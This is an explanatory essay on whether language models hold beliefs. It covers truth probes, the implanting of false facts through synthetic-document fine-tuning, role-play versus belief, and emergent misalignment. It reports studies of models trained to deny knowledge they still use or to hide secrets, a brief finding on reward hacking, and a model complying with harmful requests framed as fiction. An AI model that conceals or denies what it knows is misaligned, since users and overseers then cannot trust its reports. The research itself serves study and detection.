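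Marks and Tegmark also tested whether probes merely detect likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable next country in a base model is "France", which makes the sentence false. For negated statements about Spanish words, truth and probability correlated at −0.89 in the largest LLaMA-2 model. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets like this, so the truth probes must have used more than likelihood.

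Adding negations rules out one property that could be mistaken for truth, but others are harder to rule out. Testers have to use settled facts, so the true statements on their lists are also easy to verify online and accepted by most people in the West. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" with their data.

### Coherence

A state is coherent if its verdicts on related sentences are consistent. If it marks "The capital of Australia is Canberra" as probably true, it should mark the negation as probably false and a paraphrase as probably true. Herrmann and Levinstein also want the state to be rich enough to cover compound statements such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Theories of rational belief usually make similar demands. A more basic reason to require coherence is that if the verdicts on "Seven is larger than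 two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" differed sharply, it would be hard to say what the model believed about the two numbers. The probes that Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt were accurate on plain sentences but failed the coherence condition.

Testers can check coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it is either even or odd. Collin Burns and colleagues exploited this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), which trains probes without any true or false labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes pairs made up of a statement x⁺ and its opposite x⁻. The probe gives each one a probability p of being true, and training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of this loss:

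loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 for every input, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

Suppose most people think Australia's capital is Sydney. A probe that tracks truth might give "The capital is Sydney" a probability of 0.05 and "The capital is not Sydney" 0.95. A probe that tracks popular opinion would reverse the two numbers. For both probes, the first term of the loss is zero and the second is 0.05², so the loss is 0.0025. Training therefore doesn't favour the probe that tracks truth over the one that tracks popular opinion. A probe that reversed every answer would also do equally well, so someone still has to decide which end of the direction means "true".

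Testing the probe on more complicated sentences would rule out some of these rivals. Popular opinion isn't fully coherent, since 60% of people might believe one claim and 60% another while only 20% believe both. But Herrmann and Levinstein also mention truth in some other possible world. In a consistent fictional world where Sydney is the capital of Australia, every statement has a truth value and every logical relation holds. A probe that tracked truth in that world would pass any test of coherence and still be wrong about the real Australia.

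### Uniformity

Uniformity requires the state to work in the same way across subjects. A direction that separates true from false claims about cities should also separate them for plants and numbers. A direction that reversed when the subject changed would fail, even if it was perfectly accurate within each subject. Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity because probes are most useful on questions whose answers nobody has labelled. For example, a tester who can trust a probe only on cities cannot use it to find out what the model thinks about job applicants.

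Marks and Tegmark found mixed evidence on whether language models represent truth the same way across different kinds of statements. In the LLaMA-2 model with 13 billion parameters, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from statements of the form "x is smaller than y", but in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated in the same direction. Plain and negated statements about cities separated along nearly perpendicular directions in the middle layers of the 13-billion-parameter model and lined up only in later layers. But in both models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. That transfer is hard to explain unless the models represent truth in nearly the same way for both subjects.

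An obvious objection to requiring uniformity is that it makes the investigator's work easier but has nothing to do with belief. A model might track truth in one way for geography and in another for arithmetic, and rely on both. It seems odd to deny that such a model believes Canberra is the capital just because a probe trained on arithmetic can't detect the belief. Some philosophers think people's own beliefs are fragmented, with different beliefs active in different situations. Dispositionalists and interpretationists don't require beliefs to share a single internal code.

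Herrmann and Levinstein accept much of this. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, and grant that a model with a piecemeal system would have beliefs in some sense. But they argue that if nobody can predict where to look for the model's assessment of a new sentence, it isn't useful to say that the model has a representation of truth. They add that what counts as uniform depends on the methods available. Marks and Tegmark found that the separation between true and false sentences appeared in later layers when the sentences were more complex, perhaps because the model has to evaluate "A" and "B" before "A and B". If researchers had a rule for choosing the layer that worked across subjects, Herrmann and Levinstein would count the state as highly uniform.

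The reply justifies uniformity as a condition on measurement, but I would not treat a failure of uniformity as evidence that a model has no beliefs, because the failure might come from the probe.

Meeting the condition is some evidence, because a direction that works on subjects it was not fitted to is less likely to reflect a quirk of one dataset.

### Use

Use requires the model to rely on the state to produce its output. For some properties, this is easy to check. After the word "People", a model should predict "are" rather than "is". If a researcher edits the internal representation of "People" from plural to singular and the prediction switches to "is", the model was using the representation. Use is harder to check for beliefs because their effects depend on what else the system is doing. True beliefs help both a system that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive, though the two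 behave very differently. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing whether changing the state makes the model worse at what it is trying to do. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. If researchers shift the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends a newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state.

Marks and Tegmark ran a simpler version. They had the model label statements about Spanish words TRUE or FALSE while they shifted its activations along a probe's direction (a later section covers the design and control of such interventions). They scored the effect so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-in-means direction from the city statements scored 0.77. The logistic regression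 direction from the same statements scored only 0.13, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so a probe's accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model uses the probe's direction.

The reverse also happened. The difference-in-means direction between likely and unlikely text classified truth poorly overall, but it scored 0.70. This may be because likelihood and truth almost coincide for plain statements about Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark found the result surprising and did not fully explain it.

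These experiments changed only the labels the model gave to statements. A label is a kind of report, so the results don't show that the model would use the altered state to plan a trip or draw an inference. Friedman and Duede report that Goldstein and Levinstein regard the evidence on use as unclear.

The four conditions overlap with an earlier proposal by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), which Herrmann and Levinstein compare with their own. Harding asked when a probe has found a representation of a linguistic property, such as whether a noun is plural. She requires that the activations carry information about the property, that the model use them in the right way for its task, and that they be capable of misrepresenting the property. Her information and use criteria correspond to the accuracy and use conditions. Coherence and uniformity have no general counterpart in her proposal,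 since a plural noun has no negation and belongs to no subject area.

Herrmann and Levinstein consider a separate misrepresentation condition redundant, because any state that marks claims as true or false can mark one wrongly. Misrepresentation still matters in practice. If preference tuning led the model to believe that Sydney is Australia's capital, a tester who scores the probe against the facts would count the model's false belief as the probe's mistake.

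### What probes since 2023 have changed

The failure on negated sentences has since been largely solved. Bürger and colleagues (2024) proposed that models represent truth along two directions. As Friedman and Duede summarise it, one is a general truth direction that carries over to new statements and topics, and the other depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. The two numbers in the invented model behave the same way. With some extra processing, the resulting classifier was 94% accurate on a test set of unambiguous truths and lies, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). It used activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, which suggests the information is available well before the model produces its output.

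*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) is less optimistic and argues that most truth probes share three mistaken assumptions: that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one line, that the facts are a guide to what the model knows, and that reading the last token is enough. To test the first assumption, the researchers included statements that no model could know to be true or false, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which uses invented names. Their probe has three categories and searches the whole statement for the most informative tokens.

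One study tested 16 open models, including default and chat versions, on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Common probes did not find a reliable direction that transferred between datasets, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model. The models encoded truth and falsehood asymmetrically, and they had a third signal for statements that were neither true nor false.

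The third signal is a problem for contrast-consistent search because the method's loss favors confident outputs even when the model has no basis for them. A probe that gave 0.5 to both the Staakess statement and its negation would correctly indicate ignorance, but its loss would be 0.25, a hundred times higher than in the Sydney example.

Truth directions also respond to the surrounding text. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that probes' outputs depend on preceding sentences, sometimes including ones that should make no difference to the truth. If a probe's output shifts towards Sydney after a user's remark, the model may have formed a belief for the conversation, or the probe may only be sensitive to the remark. Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions don't determine which has happened, because they apply to a model at a single time and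 leave open how its beliefs should change as a conversation continues.

### A test of all four conditions

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested the four conditions together on a range of language models. They trained linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads, the units within an attention block that each move information between positions. The results were particularly encouraging for the attention heads.

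| Condition | How they tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether probes could separate true from false statements | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | Calibrated probes, and probes applied across datasets | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Whether probes trained on diverse data found consistent directions | Directions consistent across domains |
| Use | Steering activations along the probes' directions | Reliable changes in behaviour |

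Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism, which defines mental states by the roles they play. Their conclusion is the most direct support so far for applying the four conditions to language models, and it goes well beyond the 2023 probes. Coherence is the weakest result, which matters a lot for the Sydney case, where the question is whether the model's verdict stays the same when the wording changes. The uniformity result also depends on training the probes on diverse data, and a direction fitted to many subjects at once is weaker evidence of a common code than one that transfers to a subject absent from the training data.

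Friedman and Duede object that a state that met all four conditions might still be acceptance, the more practical attitude that Cohen distinguished from belief. Acceptance would also influence the model's output, extend across subjects and be reasonably coherent, so a probe would detect it just as readily. They propose separating the two by varying the evidence and the practical stakes. A belief should respond to evidence but not to a change in stakes alone, whereas acceptance may change with the stakes. A tester could tell the model that a wrong booking would cost the user $20 or $20,000 and see whether it treats Canberra as the capital in both cases. The tester would still need to interpret the result carefully, since a firm believer may also check first when the stakes are high, as in Bratman's ladder example.

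## Whether the model reasons from the fact

In the downstream-reasoning test, a tester gives the model tasks that never mention a fact but whose answers depend on it, and checks which version of the fact the model uses. Asking for the fact directly, such as the capital of Australia, only shows what the model says, however carefully the question is worded.

Suppose a user in Melbourne wants to watch a sitting of the federal parliament and asks how long the drive will take at an average of 88 kilometres an hour. Canberra is about 660 kilometres away by road and Sydney about 880. A model that reasons from parliament being in Canberra should answer seven and a half hours, and one that reasons from it being in Sydney should answer ten.

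One question is weak evidence, because the model may remember separately that Parliament House is in Canberra and answer without using what it represents about the capital. So the tester writes perhaps 40 questions that depend on the fact in different ways. If 27 answers fit Sydney, 9 fit Canberra and 4 are unclear, the score for Sydney is 27 ÷ (27 + 9), or 75%. This score can mislead because it leaves out unclear answers. A model that gave 12 answers that fit Sydney, 4 that fit Canberra and 24 unclear ones would also score 75%.

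The tester also needs a baseline to separate the effect of the false facts from the effect of fine-tuning in general. *What happens when you train models on false facts* describes an experiment on Llama-3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. For each of three false facts, the experimenter wrote 20 further claims that the fact would make more likely. For comparison, the experimenter also trained models on three control datasets that differed in how truthful they were.

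Researchers rarely know in advance which version of a fact a tuned model should use, so many implant a false claim themselves and test how widely it affects the model's other answers.

### Three ways to implant a false claim

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an assistant from Meta that had already gone through preference tuning. Each claim came with a "universe context", a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. The extra detail helps because it can settle what follows from the claim. For example, if gravity weakens with the cube of distance, either the year has a different length or something keeps it the same.

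The simplest method was prompting. Another model, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, wrote 20 system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), and the researchers kept the most convincing one. Prompting doesn't change the tested model's weights, so the claim is gone once the prompt is removed.

For the second method, the researchers used AlphaEdit, which edits the model's weights directly. It searches for a layer that holds an association, such as the one between baking cakes and 350°F, and adjusts that layer's feed-forward network so that the same subject leads to 450°F. To protect other knowledge, it allows only changes that leave the layer's response to a large body of reference text unchanged. AlphaEdit works on short pairs of subjects and objects, so the researchers had to break each universe context into single-sentence claims.

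Synthetic document fine-tuning, or SDF, implants a claim by training the model on many generated documents that treat it as true. A language model plans, writes and revises these documents, which include types such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents, about 20 million tokens, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The training objective is the same as in pre-training, and the model never gets a reward for asserting the claim to a user.

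The variety of the documents mattered. When the researchers instead trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of the universe context, it did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. A test using only direct questions would have missed this difference.

The apparent reliability of the documents mattered much less. It made no difference whether they cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. A notice at the top of each document saying it was false weakened only the least plausible claims. SDF can therefore produce something that works like a belief in later reasoning, although the model did not acquire it by weighing evidence as a careful person would.

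The 24 claims varied in how badly they clashed with what the model had already learned.

| Kind of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's knowledge ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 |
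| Event after the model's knowledge ends | 5 | Assad's government in Syria crushed the uprising of December 2024 |

The probability that the original model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question predicted how well SDF worked, explaining nearly 60% of the variation on most measures.

### Use, pressure and internal representation

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model reasons from a claim by setting practical tasks, asking about the claim's consequences and requesting Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a chain of plausible assumptions. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, one practical task was to write code for a smart oven. They also asked for a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Claude 4 Sonnet judged which version of the fact each response fitted.

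Prompted and SDF models both used the implanted claims widely, but they used egregious claims less in the practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed. The SDF models were trained on the claims only in English documents, but they answered open questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean just as they did in English. An implanted cubic law of gravity affected one model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

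Another implanted claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices based on Fibonacci ratios. The researchers asked for the annual tuition revenue of graduate programmes in the north-eastern United States that combine psychology with quantitative finance. The SDF model estimated $66 million, which included research partnerships. The prompted model estimated $23 million and the edited model $23.4 million. The SDF and prompted models cited the Fibonacci theory to explain demand for the programmes, but the edited model did not. Because the prompted and edited models gave almost the same figure, the judge had to rely on their written reasoning to tell whether they had used the claim. That makes the result weaker than one from the Melbourne question, where the two versions of the fact lead to different numbers.

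The second measure was whether the models maintained the claim when challenged. The researchers told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked them to find the error in a text that stated the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against it over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim. When warned about false training, the prompted Kansas model replied that voters had rejected the amendment, whereas the SDF model repeated that it had passed by 52% to 48%. SDF models generally maintained their claims, except for some of the egregious ones.

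Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason in writing before answering, and varied the length of its reasoning up to 1,200 tokens. The model switched between the false and true versions partway through its reasoning in no more than 10% of cases. They suggest that reasoning training gives models little incentive to question what they firmly hold.

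A believer should respond to good evidence, so stubbornness alone does not show belief. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the SDF models moved a long way towards it. For most kinds of claim, a search result supporting the false claim moved the original model about as far towards that claim. The models seem to defer to authoritative sources in the conversation, whether or not they are right. This complicates the Sydney case, because a model that treats the user as an authority could reason from Sydney without any lasting change in its weights.

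*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combines prompting with SDF. Each training document follows a marked block in the prompt that states the relevant fact, so the prompt can determine what the model treats as true for a conversation. These models held implanted claims better than ordinary prompted models, but gave them up more easily under repeated push-back than models with ordinary SDF.

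For the third measure, Slocum and colleagues trained truth probes on 200 true and false statements about which broad category something belongs to, such as whether a named airline is a company or a plant, and applied them to the implanted claims. In both prompted and SDF models, the probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false, except, again, when the claims were egregious. Since prompted models abandoned claims that the probes had classified as true when challenged on them, a probe result alone doesn't show that a belief is stable.

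In a stricter test, researchers looked for any direction that could separate implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each subject. The probe missed the false claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. It detected most of the other false claims.

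That doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieved them. The probe relied partly on features linked to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal something is. The generated documents also described their claims as surprising more often than ordinary web text does. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that training on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in a model's activations, and that researchers can identify the subject from them. A probe could therefore be detecting traces of the training method rather than disbelief.

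### The model that used the cubic law and rejected it

Some SDF models showed belief in one task and disbelief in another. One model used the implanted cubic law of gravity when it solved physics problems. An astronaut who weighs 800 newtons on the ground would really weigh 800 ÷ 2² = 200 newtons when twice as far from the Earth's centre, but the cubic law gives 800 ÷ 2³ = 100. When the researchers asked the same model to criticise a text that stated the cubic law, however, it correctly identified the law as false.

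Slocum and colleagues mention this case only briefly, but it fits their wider results. Asking SDF models to criticise a text greatly reduced their agreement with egregious claims and had less effect on plausible ones. In some cases, the models were better at finding the error when told that a different model had written the text.

The request may explain part of the result, because it tells the model that the text contains something false, and the formula is an obvious candidate in a passage about gravity. But the Kansas model received a similar request, and it objected to a minor detail of the abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed. Asking the gravity model to criticise a text that states the inverse square law would be a useful control. If it rejected that law too, it might be rejecting whichever formula it was shown.

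A representationalist could say that the model has stored both laws, the inverse square law from pre-training and the cubic law from fine-tuning, and that the task determines which one it retrieves. This would resemble the fragmented beliefs that some philosophers attribute to people. If this account is right, disabling the stored cubic law should change the model's calculations but leave its criticism intact. The cubic law arguably meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use but does poorly on their standard of coherence.

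On Schwitzgebel's account, the model is much like Geraldine, who sincerely denies that her son smokes but acts suspiciously when he comes home. Once researchers have described when the model uses the cubic law and when it rejects it, there may be no further fact about what it really believes. But a model that explains, plans and calculates with the law, and rejects it only when asked to find errors, is closer to believing it than a model that uses it only in textbook exercises.

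An interpretationist would look for beliefs and desires that make sense of both responses. The model may believe the real law throughout and treat the cubic law as the premise of an exercise, in which case its use of the cubic law would be acceptance or role-play. Someone who identifies belief with what guides action would find neither response decisive, because nothing depended on either. They would learn more from seeing which law the model used to plan a satellite's orbit.

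Under any of these accounts, a tester can't infer from the calculations alone that the model has a settled belief in the cubic law. A model can reason competently from a claim that it would reject on inspection, so the downstream test needs to include tasks that require the model to use the claim and tasks that require it to inspect the claim.

### Facts that models deny and still use

The Sydney case raises the reverse possibility, that a model denies a fact but still reasons from it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this.

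Researchers fine-tuned a chat version of Google's Gemma 2 9B on 500 examples of users asking about topics such as health and lifestyle. In one version, all the replies suited a woman, although nothing in the data stated the user's gender. Additional examples trained the model to deny knowing the user's gender. The researchers then asked two-choice questions whose correct answer depended on the user's gender. The original model scored at about chance, while the fine-tuned model did about as well as the original did when told the gender outright. When asked directly for the user's gender, the fine-tuned model replied that it had no information about it.

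The researchers trained another Gemma model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. When they let it choose any word to hint at, it tended to choose the secret one. They also trained Llama 3.3 70B to follow encoded instructions but refuse to reveal their meaning.

Cywiński and colleagues then tested whether a second model could work out the secrets. Several methods that relied only on text improved its guesses, and the best of these outperformed methods that read internal activations, though those helped too. The logit lens applies a model's output step to an intermediate layer to see which answer scores highest there. It picked up signs of the female gender while the model was denying that it knew the gender. The researchers selected those examples for clarity, so they don't show how common the effect was.

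These models show that training can produce a changed report, in which a model keeps using information it denies having. But in the gender experiment, the test questions resembled the training questions, so the model may have learned to give advice that suits women without representing the user as a woman. A task less like the training questions would be a better test, such as estimating what the user will spend on clothes over a year. The researchers also taught the secret and the denial in the same round of supervised fine-tuning, whereas in the Sydney case, the model learned that Canberra is the capital during pre-training and developed any tendency to agree with users later.

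Models that censor political topics are a less artificial example. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) examines Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which suppress some sensitive facts but occasionally state them correctly. The study uses 90 questions and distinguishes answers that leave out a fact from answers that contradict it. A model may leave out a fact because it doesn't know it, but ignorance is a poor explanation when the model contradicts a fact it states correctly at other times. The models were also good at classifying their own false answers.

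The facts presumably came from pre-training. If the suppression came from later training, these models are closer to the Sydney case than models with trained secrets are. But censored text may also have appeared in the pre-training data, and a model that learned both versions might have no stable belief. Classifying an answer correctly also doesn't show that the model reasons from the suppressed fact. A downstream test would use a task that depends on the fact but doesn't raise the censored topic.

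A third case comes from research on machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget particular information without retraining it from scratch. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) introduces a benchmark for facts that seem forgotten when a tester asks about them in one way but may return through related facts or several steps of inference. *LEMUR* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that reason in writing. If an unlearning method removes a fact only from the final answer, the fact can still be recovered from the reasoning. Disrupting the reasoning more aggressively can turn it into meaningless repetition.

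When an "unlearned" fact resurfaces, the model may have inferred it from related facts rather than retained it. For example, a model that had truly lost the sentence "Canberra is the capital" could reconstruct it from the location of Parliament House. Some representationalists would still call this an implicit belief. Testers who want to know whether the original representation survived would have to control for these related facts.

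### From implanted facts to Canberra

When researchers implant a claim, they know how they changed the training, but not whether the model believes the claim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that they still have to test for belief with the same methods they would use for any other claim. Even so, the SDF results make some explanations of the Sydney answer more plausible than others.

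Synthetic document finetuning usually needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to implant a claim, and egregious claims remained fragile after 40,000. These results count against the explanation that preference tuning changed a model's belief about Australia's capital. The capital is well documented, and ordinary preference tuning is unlikely to include thousands of texts that treat Sydney as the capital. It could more easily teach a model to agree with users who say it is.

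The form of the training matters too. Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic conversations could implant claims as effectively as documents if the model trained on both the user's messages and the assistant's replies. Training on the replies alone, the standard practice, was less effective. RLHF and DPO also adjust a model through its replies, so they may change what it says more easily than what it reasons from. But training on conversations can also affect a model's behavior on other topics. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training models on liberal or conservative conversations shifted their politics. The shift weakened on questions further from the training material but still affected a separate task that measured gender bias.

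Fine-tuning also makes implanted claims unusually prominent, which gives them an unfair advantage on downstream tests. With basic SDF, a model trained on false claims about an ALS drug brought up the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing in web text and marking the synthetic documents with a special tag reduced this effect but didn't remove it. Canberra has no such prominence, so a model's failure to use it in a distantly related Fermi estimate would be weaker evidence of disbelief than the same failure with an implanted claim.

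Implanted claims also do not always have the effects that researchers hope for. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapts the belief-depth tests to claims about reward hacking, exploiting flaws in a scoring system to get a high score without doing the task properly. The study found that implanting a belief about reward hacking did not stop later training on reward hacking from causing broader misbehaviour.

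The main experiments on implanted and secret facts used assistants that had already been preference-tuned, so they cannot isolate the effect of that tuning. A tester could isolate it by asking the same model the Melbourne question before and after preference tuning, in a conversation where the user has claimed that Sydney is the capital. If only the tuned version agreed about Sydney, but both versions calculated a drive of seven and a half hours, that would be good evidence that preference tuning had changed what the model said about the capital while the model still reasoned from Canberra.

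## Telling belief from role-play

A model that is good at role-play could pass most tests of downstream reasoning without believing what it says. If asked to play someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, it could calculate a ten-hour drive from Melbourne to parliament and keep to its answer when challenged. The same doubt applies to implanted claims, because training a model on thousands of documents that treat a claim as true might only teach it to act as if it believed the claim.

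### Claims that a model refuses to play along with

In October 2025, a researcher made this objection in a forum post and supported it with an experiment. The researcher fine-tuned the preference-tuned assistant Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 10,000 generated documents claiming that honey spoils quickly because it contains so much sugar, when the sugar actually helps to preserve it. The researcher then ran four tests: two kinds of multiple-choice question, open questions, and a request to work out which of two versions was true. For comparison, the researcher told the original model to pretend that the claim was true. The pretending model scored 100% on all four tests, well above the fine-tuned one. Warning it that it had just been trained on something false made almost no difference.

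Nobody thinks the pretending model believed the claim, so the tests must have been measuring something else. One reply is that testers don't normally tell a model to pretend, and a test can be good even if someone could deliberately fool it, as they could fool a pregnancy test by adding hormones to the sample. The researcher accepts this reply for ordinary models, but not for work on implanting beliefs, because models sometimes treat a flat statement of an implausible claim as an invitation to role-play. A developer who tries many ways of implanting a claim and keeps whichever scores best on the tests may therefore end up with one that indirectly tells the model to pretend.

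The researcher proposed using harmful claims instead. Developers train assistants not to hurt users, so a model that is only pretending to believe something should stop when someone is about to get hurt, whereas a model that believes the claim would see no danger. The researcher trained another copy of Llama on documents that recommended bleach as a sports drink, then asked it questions from users who clearly planned to drink it undiluted. Of all the versions of the model, the pretending one endorsed the plan most often, but only about 20% of the time, and the fine-tuned one did so less.

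The result is hard to interpret. The researcher's main guess was that the fine-tuning had been too light, and a commenter suspected that some of the documents contradicted the claim. But a model might also have learned to refuse any question about swallowing bleach, whatever it believes about sports drinks. To avoid this problem, the commenter suggested implanting a claim that is harmless alone and dangerous only when combined with something else. For example, a model that believed uranium was lighter than air might say that jumping off a building on a uranium surfboard was safe.

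*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* gives the proposal some support. The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, also a finished assistant, on about 20,000 documents saying that Qwen3 mistakenly believes a certain claim, so the model learned both the truth and its own supposed mistake. When the system prompt told it that it was Qwen, it often made the mistake on harmless subjects, such as which enzymes need lipoic acid. It generally did so less when told that it was Claude. When the mistake could injure someone, as with a claim about the conditions in which toxic nickel carbonyl forms, it made the mistake much less often even as Qwen.

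So the prospect of harm makes a model less likely to repeat a claim it has learned is false, but doesn't always stop it. In a similar experiment on whether eating laundry detergent pods is safe, the model rarely gave the dangerous answer unless the prompt explicitly asked it to role-play Qwen. The forum researcher later found that DeepSeek's R1 complied with harmful requests in a scenario that it described as fictional in its written reasoning.

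A harmful claim is thus a useful test only if the tester first checks that the same model refuses when told to pretend to believe it. Even then, endorsement is better evidence of belief than refusal is of disbelief. The test also doesn't work on models that no longer avoid harm, which include some of the most interesting cases.

### Darwin and the aether

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compared role-play with deeper kinds of training. They chose characters whose beliefs are known to differ from modern ones: ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five invented types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they had a language model write several kinds of statements, 120 of each. Four kinds matter most, and Sturgeon and colleagues illustrate them with Darwin.

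| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The main comparison is between false statements Darwin would have believed, such as that the aether exists, and ones he would have rejected, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. If playing Darwin changed what the model represents as true, a probe should rate the first kind as more true than before, but not the second. If both ratings rose, the model would just be representing false statements in general as more true.

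The researchers induced characters in two models already trained as assistants, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and the smaller Qwen3 8B. The lightest methods were a system prompt and a list of biographical questions and answers that never named the person. Persona fine-tuning went further, training the model on 300 replies written in character. The heaviest method, Open Character Training, begins with a short written constitution for the character. Another model writes replies that follow it, and DPO trains the tested model to prefer these to its own out-of-character replies. The tested model then trains on descriptions of itself written in character.

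To measure belief, the researchers trained truth probes on Marks and Tegmark's plain true and false statements and rescaled the scores:

calibrated score = (score − average for false statements) ÷ (average for true statements − average for false statements)

On this scale, a typical falsehood scores 0 and a typical truth scores 1. The "lift" is how far training raises a statement's score. If training raised the score of a statement about the aether from 0.1 to 0.4, the lift would be 0.3.

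They also ran two tests of behaviour. In both, they wrote the claim into the conversation as though the model had already said it. In the challenge test, the user then said that many experts disagreed and asked whether the model was sure. A judge model decided whether the model being tested stood by the claim. In the reasoning test, the user asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim.

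As a comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues trained models to show emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour after fine-tuning on something narrow. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, recount how Jan Betley discovered it by chance. He had trained a model to write insecure code for another experiment, and when he asked about its alignment, the model answered that it was misaligned. Sturgeon and colleagues produced the effect by training on bad medical advice. Their Llama model gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions, up from 0%. They tested this model on 13 categories of statement, from denials of historical atrocities to simple false facts.

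| Training | Probe lift (Llama / Qwen) | Stands by false claims (Llama / Qwen) | Reasons from them (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 / 0.04 | 14% / 17% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 / 0.09 | 62% / 42% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 / 0.15 | 56% / 43% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning changed little besides how the model talked. The Llama model answered in character 98% of the time when asked who it was, so the low figures don't mean that it failed to adopt the persona. In Sturgeon and colleagues' example, the model playing Darwin asserts that the aether carries light. When told that many experts disagree, it backs down while staying in character, replying that he is no physicist and shouldn't have spoken with such certainty.

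The truth of a statement seems to have affected how firmly the model held to it, even in character. Darwin's deference to physicists could be good acting, since the instructions used to generate his training replies describe him as modest and ready to acknowledge uncertainty. But modesty should also have made him less firm about true statements. Across all the characters, the fine-tuned Llama models stood by 65% of the true statements that their characters would accept, compared with 14% of the false ones. They stood by only 0.5% of the falsehoods that their characters would reject.

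Open Character Training had larger effects. The trained Llama models also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did, and their probe scores fell for truths that the character's era had rejected. Lighter methods caused no clear drop in these scores. Because the procedure combines preference training (DPO) with supervised fine-tuning, we can't tell from this result what the preference training contributed.

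The character-training lifts in the table aren't quite comparable with the others, because they measure how much more the score rose for falsehoods the character would accept than for other falsehoods. The Llama figure also comes from layer 30, around the depth where Sturgeon and colleagues found that a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on statements in chat format. At layer 56, where they measured emergent misalignment, the difference between the two kinds of falsehood was 0.20. Using the original model's probe without retraining reduced it to 0.04, while recalibrating that probe raised it to 0.39. Character training probably shifts what Llama represents as true, but the size of the shift is very uncertain.

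### How much emergent misalignment changes

In emergent misalignment, the model's activations moved along with its behaviour, which suggests that its belief changed. Several checks support this interpretation. One addressed the researchers' worry that retrained probes might be misleading because fine-tuning had rotated the truth direction. On Llama, the original probe gave a larger lift for denials of atrocities than the retrained probe did (0.48 compared with 0.29).

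The difference between the misaligned and role-playing models remained when both got the same amount of training. The researchers trained another Llama on 7,049 examples of Ada Lovelace in character, the same number as in the medical set, with the same settings. It stood by its false claims 3% of the time, compared with 46% for the misaligned model, and its probe lift was 0.17, compared with 0.44.

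A model might also score highly on the challenge test because it never backs down. To check, the researchers had the misaligned models assert ordinary truths and challenged those as well. The Llama model defended 35% of the truths, compared with 56% of the false claims. The original models were more likely to defend truths than false claims.

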